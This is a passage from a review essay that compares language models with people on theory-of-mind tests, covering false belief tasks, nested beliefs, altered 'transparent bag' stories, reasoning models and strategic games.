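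| Task | GPT-3 | People | Significant difference? | Share of people GPT-3 beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 74% | 83% | Yes | Unknown, as each person read one story |
| Beliefs within beliefs | 73% | 85% | Yes | 16% |
| Feelings in a Hemingway story | 62% | 46% | No | 73% |
| Why characters say untrue things | 83% | 86% | No | 36% |
| Indirect requests | 50% | 62% | No | 11% |
| "Some" and "not all" (first experiment) | 25% | 56% | Yes | 19% |
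| "Some" and "not all" (second experiment) | 45% | 72% | Yes | 12% |

By the significance test, GPT-3 matched people on three of the six tasks: the Hemingway story, the untrue remarks and the indirect requests. The indirect requests should not count. On the other two tasks, GPT-3 wrote explanations in its own words, and assistants rated them about as highly as people's without knowing which were which. This was an achievement for a model trained mostly to continue text, although on the Hemingway story it did no better than people who had understood the plot equally well.

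The test of beliefs within beliefs gives the clearest sign of a difference between models and people. GPT-3's accuracy fell after four levels of nesting and was indistinguishable from chance beyond five, while people stayed above chance through seven. GPT-3's accuracy did not drop on control questions that were nested as deeply but involved no mental states, such as who takes biology with whose sister, so long and complicated sentences cannot fully explain the drop. The test used only four stories, so the exact level at which GPT-3 failed is not very informative.

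Jones and colleagues also ran the distributional baseline analysis, which was possible only for the four tasks in which they had varied what a character knew or believed: false belief, beliefs within beliefs, indirect requests, and "some" and "not all". In all four, people's answers showed an effect that GPT-3's predictions did not fully explain. The analysis was not possible for the other two tasks, which were the only ones on which GPT-3 plausibly equalled people.

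### GPT-4 and the faux pas test

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared people with three later models: GPT-4, its predecessor GPT-3.5, and Meta's open model LLaMA2-70B. About 50 people took each of five tests, 250 in all, and follow-up experiments brought the total to 1,907. Each model took every test 15 times, in separate chats. Four of the tests were already public, so the researchers wrote new items for them in case the models had learned the old ones from their training text.

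| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Near perfect, like people | Near perfect, like people | Near perfect, like people |
| Recognising irony | Above people | Below people | Below people |
| Understanding hints | Above people | No significant difference | Below people |
| Why characters say untrue things | Above people | No significant difference | Below people |
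| Recognising a faux pas | Below people | Far below people | Above people |

GPT-4's advantage on irony and hints was only just significant (p = .040 for each), but it was much clearer on the untrue remarks. For GPT-3.5 on hints, Strachan and colleagues found no significant difference and reported a Bayes factor of 0.33. The scores were therefore about three times as likely if GPT-3.5 and people did equally well as if they did not, which is modest evidence for a match.

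Participants in this study hardly ever made a mistake about false beliefs, whereas those in Trott and colleagues' study were wrong about one time in six. The two groups came from different recruitment sites and answered in different formats. Human-level performance on a false belief task therefore varies between experiments, and a model can reach it in one and miss it in another. When everyone scores close to 100%, the test also cannot reveal any remaining differences.

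The faux pas test was the exception for GPT-4. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa comes round, calls the curtains horrible, and says she hopes Jill will replace them. Participants have to say whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, and the scoring guide counts only "no" as correct. GPT-4 correctly answered that Jill would be hurt, but it tended to reply that the story did not make clear what Lisa knew. Strachan and colleagues examined 349 answers from the two GPT models, and only two were that the speaker did know.

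They considered three explanations. GPT-4 might have been unable to infer what Lisa knew. It might have identified several possibilities without being able to rank them. Or it might have identified the most likely one but not committed to it, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it to avoid unsupported statements. To distinguish between these explanations, they asked instead whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or did not know. GPT-4 answered every question correctly, which supports the third explanation.

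But "she didn't know" was the right answer to every one of these questions, so a model could get a perfect score by always giving that answer. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote three versions of each of six new stories. The speaker's remark suggested ignorance in one version, suggested knowledge in another, and was neutral in the third. GPT-4's answers shifted between the versions in the same directions as those of 900 new human participants. LLaMA2-70B, which had beaten people on the original test, did not distinguish the neutral version from the one that suggested knowledge. It also reported in every case that someone had said something offensive. Like GPT-3's 50% on the indirect requests, its score above the human average did not show that it had the ability being tested.

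GPT-4 still differed somewhat from people when the remark was neutral. It declined to choose in 42 of 90 answers (47%), while people did so in 28 of 303 (9%). Counting this against its ability to attribute beliefs would be harsh, because Lisa might have known about the curtains and been rude. We would not conclude that a cautious person who pointed this out lacked a theory of mind. GPT-4 did not match the human average on the original wording, but the follow-ups show that its answers depended on what the speaker knew.

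The 15 chats were repeated runs of one model, so they are more like one person taking a test 15 times than like 15 people. Adding runs makes a model's score on these items more precise, but gives no further information about how it would do on other stories.

### Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs

GPT-3 had struggled with deeply nested beliefs. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on new stories of about 200 words each. Readers judged statements about the characters as true or false. The researchers classified the statements by *order*, the number of mental states involved, counting the reader's own as the first. "I think that you believe that she knows" is third-order, and the hardest statements were sixth-order. Each story also came with factual statements of matching complexity.

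| Order | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 96% |
| 3 | 95% | 93% |
| 4 | 73% | 82% |
| 5 | 82% | 98% |
| 6 | 93% | 82% |
| All | 89% | 90% |

GPT-4's overall score did not differ significantly from people's. Google's Flan-PaLM came close with 84%. GPT-3.5 scored 52%, and Google's LaMDA scored 50% by answering "true" to almost everything.

Street and colleagues scored humans by majority vote. More than 29,000 people each judged one statement, and a statement counted as correct for humans if most of the people who judged it were right. If 60% of people judged each statement correctly, the average person would score 60% but the majority would score 100%. A majority vote also removes much of the noise from inattentive participants, which matters here because the researchers used no attention checks. GPT-4 therefore matched the majority's score, which is harder to match than the average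 participant's when most people are right, but these figures do not show where GPT-4 would rank among individuals.

Street and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4 outperformed adults on sixth-order statements, 93% to 82%, but the difference was not significant by their own test. The only order with a significant difference was the fifth, where people did better. Each order had just 14 statements, which the researchers presented in four conditions, so one badly worded statement could move a score by seven points. The overall result is good evidence that GPT-4 could handle nested beliefs about as well as people on these stories, but little can be concluded from how the scores varied between orders.

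### Forty-one open models

OpenAI has since withdrawn the version of GPT-3 that Trott and colleagues tested. In 2026, Trott and colleagues used the same passages to test 41 models whose parameters anyone can download. Fourteen (34%) were sensitive to what the character knew, and the best scored 74.5%, the same as GPT-3. The average was only 56.4%, but it depends heavily on how many small models the researchers included, since accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with every tenfold increase in size. They also tested seven larger models, most with 70 billion parameters or more. All seven were sensitive to what the character knew, with scores between 57.8% and 73.4%.

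The researchers worried that asking models to complete a sentence might have disadvantaged those trained to follow instructions. When they asked a question instead, these models' average score rose from 59.4% to 62%, but the best of them did not improve.

None of the 41 models, nor any of the seven larger ones, fully predicted people's answers. Even after the researchers controlled for each model's log-odds, people's answers still depended on the character's knowledge.

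All 41 models responded less strongly than people to what the character knew, although their bias towards the original location after "thinks" was typically about as strong as people's. Trott and colleagues plausibly suggest that the bias may be easier to learn from the statistics of language because a model can pick it up from how writers use a single word, whereas working out what a character knows requires keeping track of who was in the room when the object moved.

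The study also measured shared errors, which few studies do. The researchers tested how well each model's log-odds predicted how often people named the original location after reading each passage. The best model accounted for 26% of the variation in people's answers across passages. Only about three of the retained participants had read each version of a story, so much of this variation must have been noise that no model could predict, and 26% understates the similarity. Even so, the result is not nearly enough to show that people and models find the same stories hard.

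Trott and colleagues left out the strongest commercial models because the developers do not disclose how they trained them. That makes sense for a study of what language statistics alone can explain, but the results do not show that the best models of 2026 fall short of people on these passages. The researchers think such models might well do better.

### The newest comparisons with people

The most recent experiments with human baselines mostly use GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Stronger models have come out since, so these results are better treated as a minimum for what the leading models can do now.

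An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tests models for the *curse of knowledge*, a bias in which adults who know where an object is tend to overestimate the chance that a mistaken character will look there. GPT-5 did not show this bias. Whatever it had learned about the object's location, it gave a probability of about 100% to the container where the character had reason to look and 0% to the container that held the object. The older GPT-4o erred in almost the opposite direction, giving the container where the character had reason to look a probability of only 43% when the model did not know where the object was, and about 77% when it did.

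GPT-5 did better than people and so did not share their errors. We would hardly deny that a person immune to the curse of knowledge can attribute beliefs, so this result does not weaken the case for ascribing the ability to GPT-5. But people have to set aside their own knowledge to answer, and the result suggests that GPT-5 may not be doing the same.

The two games that Sohail and colleagues used allow a closer comparison of behaviour over many rounds. In the inspection game, where an employee benefits from anticipating when the employer will check, people earned 0.545 on a scale from 0 to 1 and GPT-5 earned 0.533. The difference was not significant, and the reported uncertainty ranged from GPT-5 doing slightly better than people to doing a little over half a standard deviation worse. This result is much more informative than the one for indirect requests, though it still allows for a moderate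 gap. Other models did far worse without help. DeepSeek chose to work in about 1% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in about 5%, so both gave the same answer in nearly every round.

GPT-5 clearly outperformed people at rock-paper-scissors against computer opponents. The opponents used strategies at three levels of sophistication, from simple ones to ones that took the player's expectations into account. As the opponents became more sophisticated, people did slightly worse and GPT-5 did better. GPT-5's advantages in time and memory do not easily explain why its lead grew.

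Sohail and colleagues also compared how people and GPT-5 played the inspection game by fitting several strategies to their choices. A player might repeat choices that have been rewarded, predict the employer's next choice from past ones, or also consider how their own choices affect what the employer expects. The last strategy, the most sophisticated, best described both people and GPT-5. Simulated players using it reproduced how often people worked, how often they changed their choice, and what they earned. The simulations for GPT-5 matched its work rate and earnings, but the simulated players changed their choice in only 43% of rounds, compared with 53% for GPT-5. In rock-paper-scissors, different strategies fitted people and GPT-5 best.

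Comparisons of individuals are also limited because runs of the same model varied much less than people did. The researchers therefore could not properly test whether GPT-5 runs that used more sophisticated reasoning also earned more, as they had found among people. A hundred similar runs also cannot reproduce the human range of ability, even if their average is close to the human average.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models and 40 people could produce a specified belief in a character, rather than infer one, by moving objects and characters between rooms. On goals that involved a false belief, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and was the only model to outperform people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 48% of the time and did not differ significantly from people. The human participants had first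 passed two simple screening tasks and used a visual interface, while the models worked in text.

Slater and colleagues also compared results across five settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception. People's overall success rate varied by about 1 percentage point between settings, and GPT-5's by nearly 5. The researchers suggest that the models may lack the single general ability that people seem to have. However, with 120 tasks in each setting, luck alone could make GPT-5's success rate vary by up to about 4 points, so its results only weakly support this suggestion.

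### Which grades models have reached

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, concludes that models now match human behaviour and performance on static tests, with limited evidence that the match extends to how they represent beliefs. This is a fair summary of the leading models' average scores, but it overstates the match if "behaviour" includes making the same mistakes as humans.

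| Grade of match | Where models have reached it | Where they have not, or nobody has checked |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | GPT-3, 14 of 41 open models and all seven larger ones on Sean's kind of story; GPT-4 on faux pas | GPT-3 on indirect requests |
| Equal average | GPT-4 on false beliefs, irony, hints, untrue remarks and nested beliefs; GPT-5 in rock-paper-scissors and in producing false beliefs, and approximately in the inspection game | GPT-4 on faux pas as usually worded; all 41 open models on Sean's kind of story |
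| Within the human range | GPT-3 on five tasks, but near the bottom on three of them | Seldom reported for newer models |
| Shared errors | Partly, in some open models, including the bias after "thinks" | GPT-5 lacks the curse of knowledge |
| Full prediction | None | Untested for GPT-4 and GPT-5 |

The argument from varied experiments depends mostly on one model matching the average human score across a wide range of tests. GPT-4 has the broadest record, having equalled or beaten people on five of six kinds of test. GPT-5's results are stronger but come from fewer tasks, and nobody has yet compared it with people on both those tasks and the ones GPT-4 took.

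## Shortcuts, and failures when the story is slightly changed

GPT-4's scores would be much less impressive if it had reached them by a shortcut, such as naming the old location whenever a character leaves the room. Researchers can design stories to catch any shortcut they have thought of. To find others, they can change a detail in a story that a model has answered correctly and see whether its answer changes when it should. Much of the dispute about shortcuts concerns one set of stories and critics' changes to them.

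### What Kosinski's controls rule out

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023; final version in PNAS, 2024) tested 11 models on 40 newly written false belief tasks. Half involve a moved object, like Sean's book, and half a container with the wrong label. In one of the latter, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before, and she reads the label without looking inside. The model has to complete one sentence about what Sam sees when she opens the bag, and another in which she phones a friend to say what she has found. The right answers are "popcorn" and "chocolate".

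Each task also includes three control stories in which Sam's belief is true.

| Story | What Sam should tell her friend | A shortcut that gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original | chocolate | Name what is in the bag |
| She looks inside, then reads the label | popcorn | Name whatever the character reads on the label |
| The label is correct | popcorn | Assume the character is always mistaken |
| A cousin phones to tell her it is popcorn, and she believes this | popcorn | Name the label unless she has looked inside |

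Kosinski then swapped popcorn and chocolate in all four stories, to detect models that merely favour one of the words. This gave eight stories with two sentences each to complete, and a model had to get all 16 answers right to solve the task. Guessing between the two words would succeed about once in 65,000 attempts.

GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, including 90% of those about containers and 60% of those about moved objects. The controls made a much bigger difference to davinci-003, a late version of GPT-3. It solved 90% of the original tasks, but only 60% after Kosinski revised the stories to remove unintended clues, and 20% once he added the controls. GPT-4's score fell from 95% to 75%.

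The all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates the gap between the two models. If errors were independent, a model that got 98% of individual answers right would solve about 72% of the tasks (0.98¹⁶), while one that got 90% right would solve about 19%. The scoring also makes Kosinski's comparison with children unfair to GPT-4. He equates its score of 75% with the average for six-year-olds across 178 earlier studies, but notes that those studies usually scored children less strictly.

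The controls rule out shortcuts that depend on a single cue, but not a rule with several clauses, such as "if the character looked inside, or someone told her, name the contents; otherwise name the label". Such a rule would not need many clauses, because Kosinski used the same few kinds of control throughout. He also found that models' scores on the two kinds of task were almost perfectly correlated (0.98), and took this as a sign of a single underlying factor, such as an ability to detect false beliefs. But newer and larger models tend to be better at most things, so their scores on tests of two unrelated abilities could also be highly correlated.

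### The transparent bag

Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) responded to the first version of Kosinski's study. Ullman took one story of each kind that davinci-003 had passed and made four variations of each. In the best-known variation, the bag is made of transparent plastic. Sam would almost certainly see the popcorn when reading the label, but the model still completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate", giving it a probability of 95%.

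The model did better when the sentence was about what Sam, delighted with her find, loves eating. It gave "popcorn" 58% and "chocolate" 36%. Ullman originally reported "chocolate" here too, but he later traced that result to an extra space he had typed between two sentences. The model's answer was therefore sensitive to spacing, which has little to do with beliefs.

In the moved-object story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box.

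| Change to the story | Probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Sam's bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam to ignore the label, and she believes the friend | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat is *on* the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat | 97% |
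| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

Natalie Shapira and colleagues systematically applied changes of this kind to Kosinski's stories and also tested models on other theory of mind tasks. They concluded that the models relied on shallow heuristics. When the container was transparent, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right 18.8% of the time.

Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of his 40 tasks, and that failing some tasks does not show that a model can't solve others. He also suggested that davinci-003 might simply not understand transparency. Similarly, children from poor families once failed an intelligence test item because they didn't know what a regatta was, so the item did not fairly test their ability.

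Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested this kind of explanation by adding one missing inference at a time to the transparent-container stories. They used 14 stories and sampled 20 answers to each version. The figures below are for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which had solved 90% of Kosinski's container tasks.

| Change to the transparent-container story | Correct answers |
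|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She also recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She also visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 90% |

Explaining what "transparent" means made no difference, so vocabulary was probably not the main problem. The versions with "recognises what the label says" and "visualises" helped much less, so the improvement was not merely due to a longer story or the mention of a mental state. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2025 study in which spelling out such implications also removed many of the errors on Ullman's stories.

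Pi and colleagues treat this inference as common sense that the task happens to require, which seems too generous to GPT-4. Working out what people know from what they can see is a large part of belief attribution, and it is the part that the chimpanzee experiments tested. GPT-4 had to be told that Sam recognises the popcorn, which is most of the answer. It did use the hint correctly to override the label, though, which a model that always named the label would not have done.

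### When one failure should outweigh many successes

Ullman concludes from his results that "outlying failure cases should outweigh average success rates". Suppose a machine correctly answers a hundred questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7, but fails completely on 213 × 261. We should not credit it with 99% success at multiplication, because the failure suggests that it memorised the easy products.

This is convincing because of which questions the machine got right and wrong. Someone who can multiply and someone who has memorised a times table will both know 5 × 5, so a hundred correct answers to questions like that do not distinguish them. They should perform very differently on 213 × 261. The kind of wrong answer also matters. The right answer is 55,593, so 55,493 looks like a slip by someone who can multiply, while 25 does not.

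The same reasoning applies to altered stories. The table below uses illustrative numbers to compare a belief tracker, which works out what the character believes, with a shortcut user, which does not.

| Kind of story | Belief tracker passes | Shortcut user passes | Effect of a pass on the odds of belief tracking | Effect of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary false belief story | 0.95 | 0.95 | none | none |
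| Altered story that people find easy | 0.9 | 0.1 | multiplied by 9 | divided by 9 |
| Altered story that half of people fail | 0.5 | 0.1 | multiplied by 5 | divided by 1.8 |

Ullman's principle that failures should outweigh successes therefore holds when the successes come from ordinary stories and the failures come from altered stories that people find easy. It doesn't hold in general, because a success on one of those altered stories should count as much as a failure on one.

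Ullman's results suggest that davinci-003 used a shortcut. In all eight altered stories, the model put most of its probability on the wrong answer, and each time it was the answer that would have been right in the unaltered story. Occasional lapses would have produced more scattered errors. How much weight each failure deserves depends on how people do on the same stories, which Ullman had not measured.

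### People fail some of the altered stories too

Ullman assumed his changes would not matter to anyone with a theory of mind. Strachan and colleagues tested this on 757 people, alongside the models in their main study. They applied four of his changes to each of three stories about a moved object, and asked each person a question about one story. In one of the three, Lucy leaves a carton of orange juice in a cupboard and goes to school, and Mia moves it to the fridge.

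People also failed when the containers were transparent and when the juice was *on* the cupboard and the fridge. They were likely to answer that Lucy would look where she had left the juice. They did better when Mia had texted Lucy about her plan to move it, and when the question was about where Mia would look. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed in both situations where people failed, and also when Lucy had received the text. Hu and colleagues note that models did significantly worse than people on these altered stories.

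Strachan and colleagues point out that in the versions people failed, Lucy can only discover the truth after she gets home. The question is where she will look when she comes back, and a reader could reasonably imagine her going straight to the cupboard. The stories also include the sentence "She doesn't know what happened in the kitchen when she was away", which encourages that answer. If we would not conclude from this mistake that a person cannot attribute beliefs, then under the parity condition we should not conclude it about a model. The text message version is different because the message changes what Lucy believes before she returns. People did better on it, so the models' failure there is more serious.

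These results do not justify discounting the models' failures on Sam's transparent bag. Strachan and colleagues altered only stories about moved objects, in which a character has just entered a room, whereas Sam has to look at the bag to read its label. People might find her story much easier. Hu and colleagues cite the human errors when they discuss the bag, but no participant in Strachan and colleagues' experiment read a story about a bag.

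An anonymous reviewer of the study thought the human errors were a poor defence of the models. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, the reviewer compared this defence to excusing a machine that fails new multiplication problems because people get some wrong too. The reviewer asked whether people's errors reflect their competence or only their performance, and whether models make mistakes in the same way. Strachan and colleagues answered that a model's failure is hard to interpret when people fail too, and that a model might fail because it does not understand transparency. The reviewer had already pointed out that the original task also requires some physics, since a reader has to know that people can't see into a room they have left.

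The reviewer is right that shared failures don't show that the reasons for them are the same. But one of the reviewer's examples shows how hard it is to write a good altered story. Anna puts concert tickets in the side pocket of her purse and leaves the purse with Beth while she goes to the bathroom. Beth thinks about taking the tickets out, but moves them to the front pocket only after Anna has come back. GPT-4 answered that Anna would check the side pocket. The reviewer presented this as a mistake, but the story leaves open whether Anna was watching when Beth moved the tickets.

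### Right or wrong for the wrong reasons

Hu, Ullman and colleagues argue that a model can pass or fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. They would prefer to compare the computations behind people's and models' answers, but this problem affects any test.

A model can pass by relying on what is usually true of the world. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model might answer that Anne will look in the kitchen merely because forks are usually kept there. Kosinski's reversed stories can detect this, because the same shortcut gives the wrong answer when the fork starts in the bedroom.

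Test items can also end up in a model's training data, which researchers call *contamination*. Hu and colleagues are particularly concerned about *training away*, in which developers update a model on the items it got wrong without changing how it works. They imagine a machine that multiplies by looking up answers in a table. Whenever it fails, someone adds the missing answer, so it improves steadily without ever learning to multiply. Training away is hardest to detect in commercial models, because companies can update them at any time, perhaps using questions that researchers have submitted. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing open models that stay fixed.

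Conversely, a model may fail because a change that blocks a shortcut also makes the story harder to follow. The model may have to keep track of more characters, reason about materials, or understand an unfamiliar word. The wording can also mislead. In an item from Shapira's stress tests, a hard drive contains audio files, "yet, confusingly", its label is for video files. A new engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. The correct answer is that she believes her boss, but "confusingly" leads the reader to expect someone to be confused.

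Adding true but obvious facts can have a similar effect. If a story includes the fact that Sam can't smell or taste what's in the transparent bag, a reader may conclude that she can rely only on the label. Hu and colleagues suspect that training models to be cooperative makes this worse, because it may reward them for reading meaning into details that don't matter. People may be better at ignoring such details when they know they are taking a test.

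So a harder test is not always better. If a product could harm its users, it may be sensible to require that it succeed however complicated the situation. But to find out whether a model can attribute beliefs, researchers need to know what else each story requires and test for that separately. For instance, they could first ask whether Sam can see the popcorn, and then ask what she believes.

### Whether developers trained models for the test

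In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter to PNAS about Kosinski's study, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) suggest that developers probably trained or engineered newer models to solve theory of mind tasks. They base this on the sudden jump in scores. That is weak evidence, because under Kosinski's scoring, raising the accuracy of individual answers from 90% to 98% would produce most of the jump.

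Their prediction about errors is more useful. A model trained on false belief stories should attribute false beliefs to characters who don't have them, as long as the story looks familiar, and they suggest testing this with a transparent container. GPT-4 had already made this mistake in the experiments by Pi and colleagues. But GPT-3.5 made it just as often, although it had solved only 20% of Kosinski's tasks, so the mistake doesn't explain why GPT-4 did so much better. It also doesn't show that anyone deliberately trained the models on such stories, since the models could have learned the usual plot from ordinary text.

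Kosinski does not appear to have published a reply, but he anticipates part of the objection in his paper. He argues that exposure to similar stories is unavoidable and might be how the ability arises in both models and children. This is a good answer only if the model learned something general about beliefs.

### Reasoning models on new altered stories

Many newer models are *reasoning models*, trained to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested whether these models still fail on Ullman's alterations. His stories had been public since 2023, so the researchers wrote a new one for each kind of change. Sam's bag became a see-through shoe box full of toys, labelled "nike shoes". They scored both the answer and the explanation, giving half marks for a partly correct response.

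| Model | Unreadable or misleading labels, see-through box, and warnings from others (10 questions) | Object moved between transparent containers, or placed *on* them (4 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 10 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 1 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 7 | 0 |

These models handled most of the changes that davinci-003 had failed on. They still failed on two, the same two that people failed on in the experiment by Strachan and colleagues. De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because they can't picture the scene. A simpler explanation is that the expected answer is doubtful. In their story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase while Adu is out. Ullman's story said that John looked around the room when he returned, but Adu only enters, so it is not obviously wrong to answer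 that he will look on the chest rather than on the suitcase.

According to the summary of Claude's reasoning, that story was "a classic false belief task", so Adu would look where he had left the flower. This is less reassuring, because Claude may have recognised a familiar plot and supplied its usual ending. However, the summary may not accurately reflect how Claude reached its answer, and people might have made the same mistake in the same way.

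Benchmark results that de Haan and colleagues reproduce from work by Hyunwoo Kim and others provide stronger evidence of this habit. One benchmark, ParaphrasedToMi, includes true belief and false belief questions about stories in which objects are moved. The table shows scores for three OpenAI models, including o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | False belief | True belief |
|---|---|---|
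| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

With more effort, o3-mini became almost perfect on false beliefs and much worse on true ones, while its average stayed at about 64%. Pang and colleagues predicted this pattern. A model that expected every character to be mistaken would score 100% on false beliefs and 0% on true ones. Not every model showed the pattern, since o1's true belief score rose from 37% to 49% with more effort, and these models are older than GPT-5. But it shows why a high score on false belief stories alone, even altered ones, would not answer the objection about shortcuts.

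De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, without giving them a new ability. On this view, odd wording had distracted the earlier models from answers they could work out. They describe a case in which Jake fills a shoe box with toys, writes a misleading label, and then reads it. Without reasoning, Claude first answered that the label would override Jake's memory of filling the box. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself. Perhaps Claude had the ability all along, but it may also have taken the question as a hint that its answer was wrong.

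### Telling a general ability from absorbed test items

The success of reasoning models is good evidence against the cruder shortcuts, such as always trusting the label, but weaker evidence against models having learned a list of exceptions from Ullman's paper and the many discussions of it. A model that had learned "transparent container, so the belief is true" would pass even with new characters and objects.

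Claude scored 10 with reasoning and 7 without. This is slight evidence that it hadn't simply memorised the answers, because it should then have known them in both conditions. But the difference depends on a few questions, the test had only one story for each kind of change, and no people took the same test.

Pang and colleagues propose two further tests. The first checks whether older models improve without any change to their parameters, which they would take as a sign that patterns in the training data are enough to solve the tasks. But de Haan and colleagues interpret improvements from better prompts as a sign that the models already had the ability, so such a result would not settle the question. The second test is more promising and uses stories with a radically different structure from anything published. Researchers could run it on an open model with searchable training text, to check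 that the text contained nothing similar.

Researchers could also reverse the published alterations. Suppose Sam finds the transparent bag in a pitch-dark cellar and reads the raised letters on its label with her fingers. She should now believe it contains chocolate. A model that had learned to treat "transparent" as a sign of a true belief would answer "popcorn". In a matching version, she switches on a torch before she touches the label, and the right answer is "popcorn" again. People should take both versions too, to show which mistakes humans commonly make. A model that did as well as people on many such pairs, each built around a different unpublished change, could not be relying on a list of the published alterations.

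## Answering questions about beliefs and acting on them

A model could get every altered story right and still have passed mostly tests with the same format. GPT-4 equalled or beat people on five of six types of test, but in all of them it read a short text and answered questions about the characters. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call such tests "spectatorial", because whoever takes them predicts events they have no part in. The chimpanzee experiments behind the argument from varied experiments tested what the animals did. Researchers couldn't ask a chimpanzee what its rival had seen, so they watched whether it went for the food. A large collection of stories may therefore not count as a wide range of experiments in Halina's sense.

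### Predicting a partner and playing against one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most theory of mind tests for language models are broken for this reason. They distinguish *literal theory of mind*, the ability to predict what another agent will do, from *functional theory of mind*, the ability to adapt one's behaviour to that agent.

Their simplest experiment is 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that plays the same move every time. One prompt asks the model for its own move and another asks it to predict the partner's. A win earns 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The researchers measure functional theory of mind by regret, the number of points a player gives up by not playing as well as possible against this partner:

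regret per round = (points of the best possible player − points of the model) / number of rounds

Against a partner that always plays rock, the best player always plays paper and earns 1 point a round. Someone who chooses at random averages 0, which is 1 point less than the best player, so their regret is 1. The researchers also calculated what each model's regret would have been if it had always played the move that beats the one it predicted.

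| Player | Correct predictions | Actual regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| A simple program that counts the partner's moves | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

LLaMA-2 70B almost always predicted its partner's move correctly but played little better than chance. Mixtral's actual regret was about ten times the regret it would have had if it had acted on its predictions, and the ratio was similar in two other games, a cooperative one and the prisoner's dilemma.

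We expect people to act on their predictions. If Anna tells us that her opponent is about to play rock, and she wants to win, we expect her to play paper. If she plays scissors, we wonder whether she has misunderstood the rules or is losing on purpose, and we rarely consider that her prediction might have no connection with her choice. Psychologists can therefore ask people for predictions and assume that the same understanding guides what they do. Riemer and colleagues point out that nobody has justified this assumption for models. A model produces its prediction and its move in response to different prompts, and training it to continue text rewards the prediction much more directly than the move. Within the LLaMA-2 family, further training on instructions tended to make the predictions worse and the play better.

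These games are a poor test of belief attribution, though. The counting program did better than any of the models in the table, and nobody would say it attributes beliefs. Riemer and colleagues accept this, since by functional theory of mind they mean only a way of behaving, which needs no model of anyone's mind. The models' failures are also hard to interpret. When the researchers told LLaMA-3 70B what its partner was about to play, its regret in rock-paper-scissors fell from 0.44 to 0.24. A player told the next move has nothing left to infer about the partner, so the remaining regret must have come from something else, such as trouble working out which move wins or losing track of a long history.

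No people played these games, and the models are old. A newer 32-billion-parameter model, trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, predicted the move of the partner with one move correctly only 64% of the time, yet had a regret of just 0.07 against it. A model can therefore also act better than it predicts. Against partners that responded to its own play, the same model did very well in the cooperative game and badly in the other two.

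Frontier models have since done better than people at a harder version. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg et al., 2026) used existing data from 411 people, who had each played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one of 15 programs. Some programs followed a fixed pattern 90% of the time, while others looked for patterns in the player's moves and countered them. The researchers gave models the same payoffs and closely matched instructions. Frontier models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 won more often than people, and against more complex opponents. LLaMA-2's failure therefore looks like a limitation of early models.

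### Stating what Mary knows and predicting what she will do

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated a gap earlier, using only written stories. It contains 1,147 two-sentence stories, written with the help of language models and each approved by three human annotators. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions, each with two options. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? If she paid, was that reasonable?

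Guessing would get half of each kind right. The results below include models that the researchers added in a later version.

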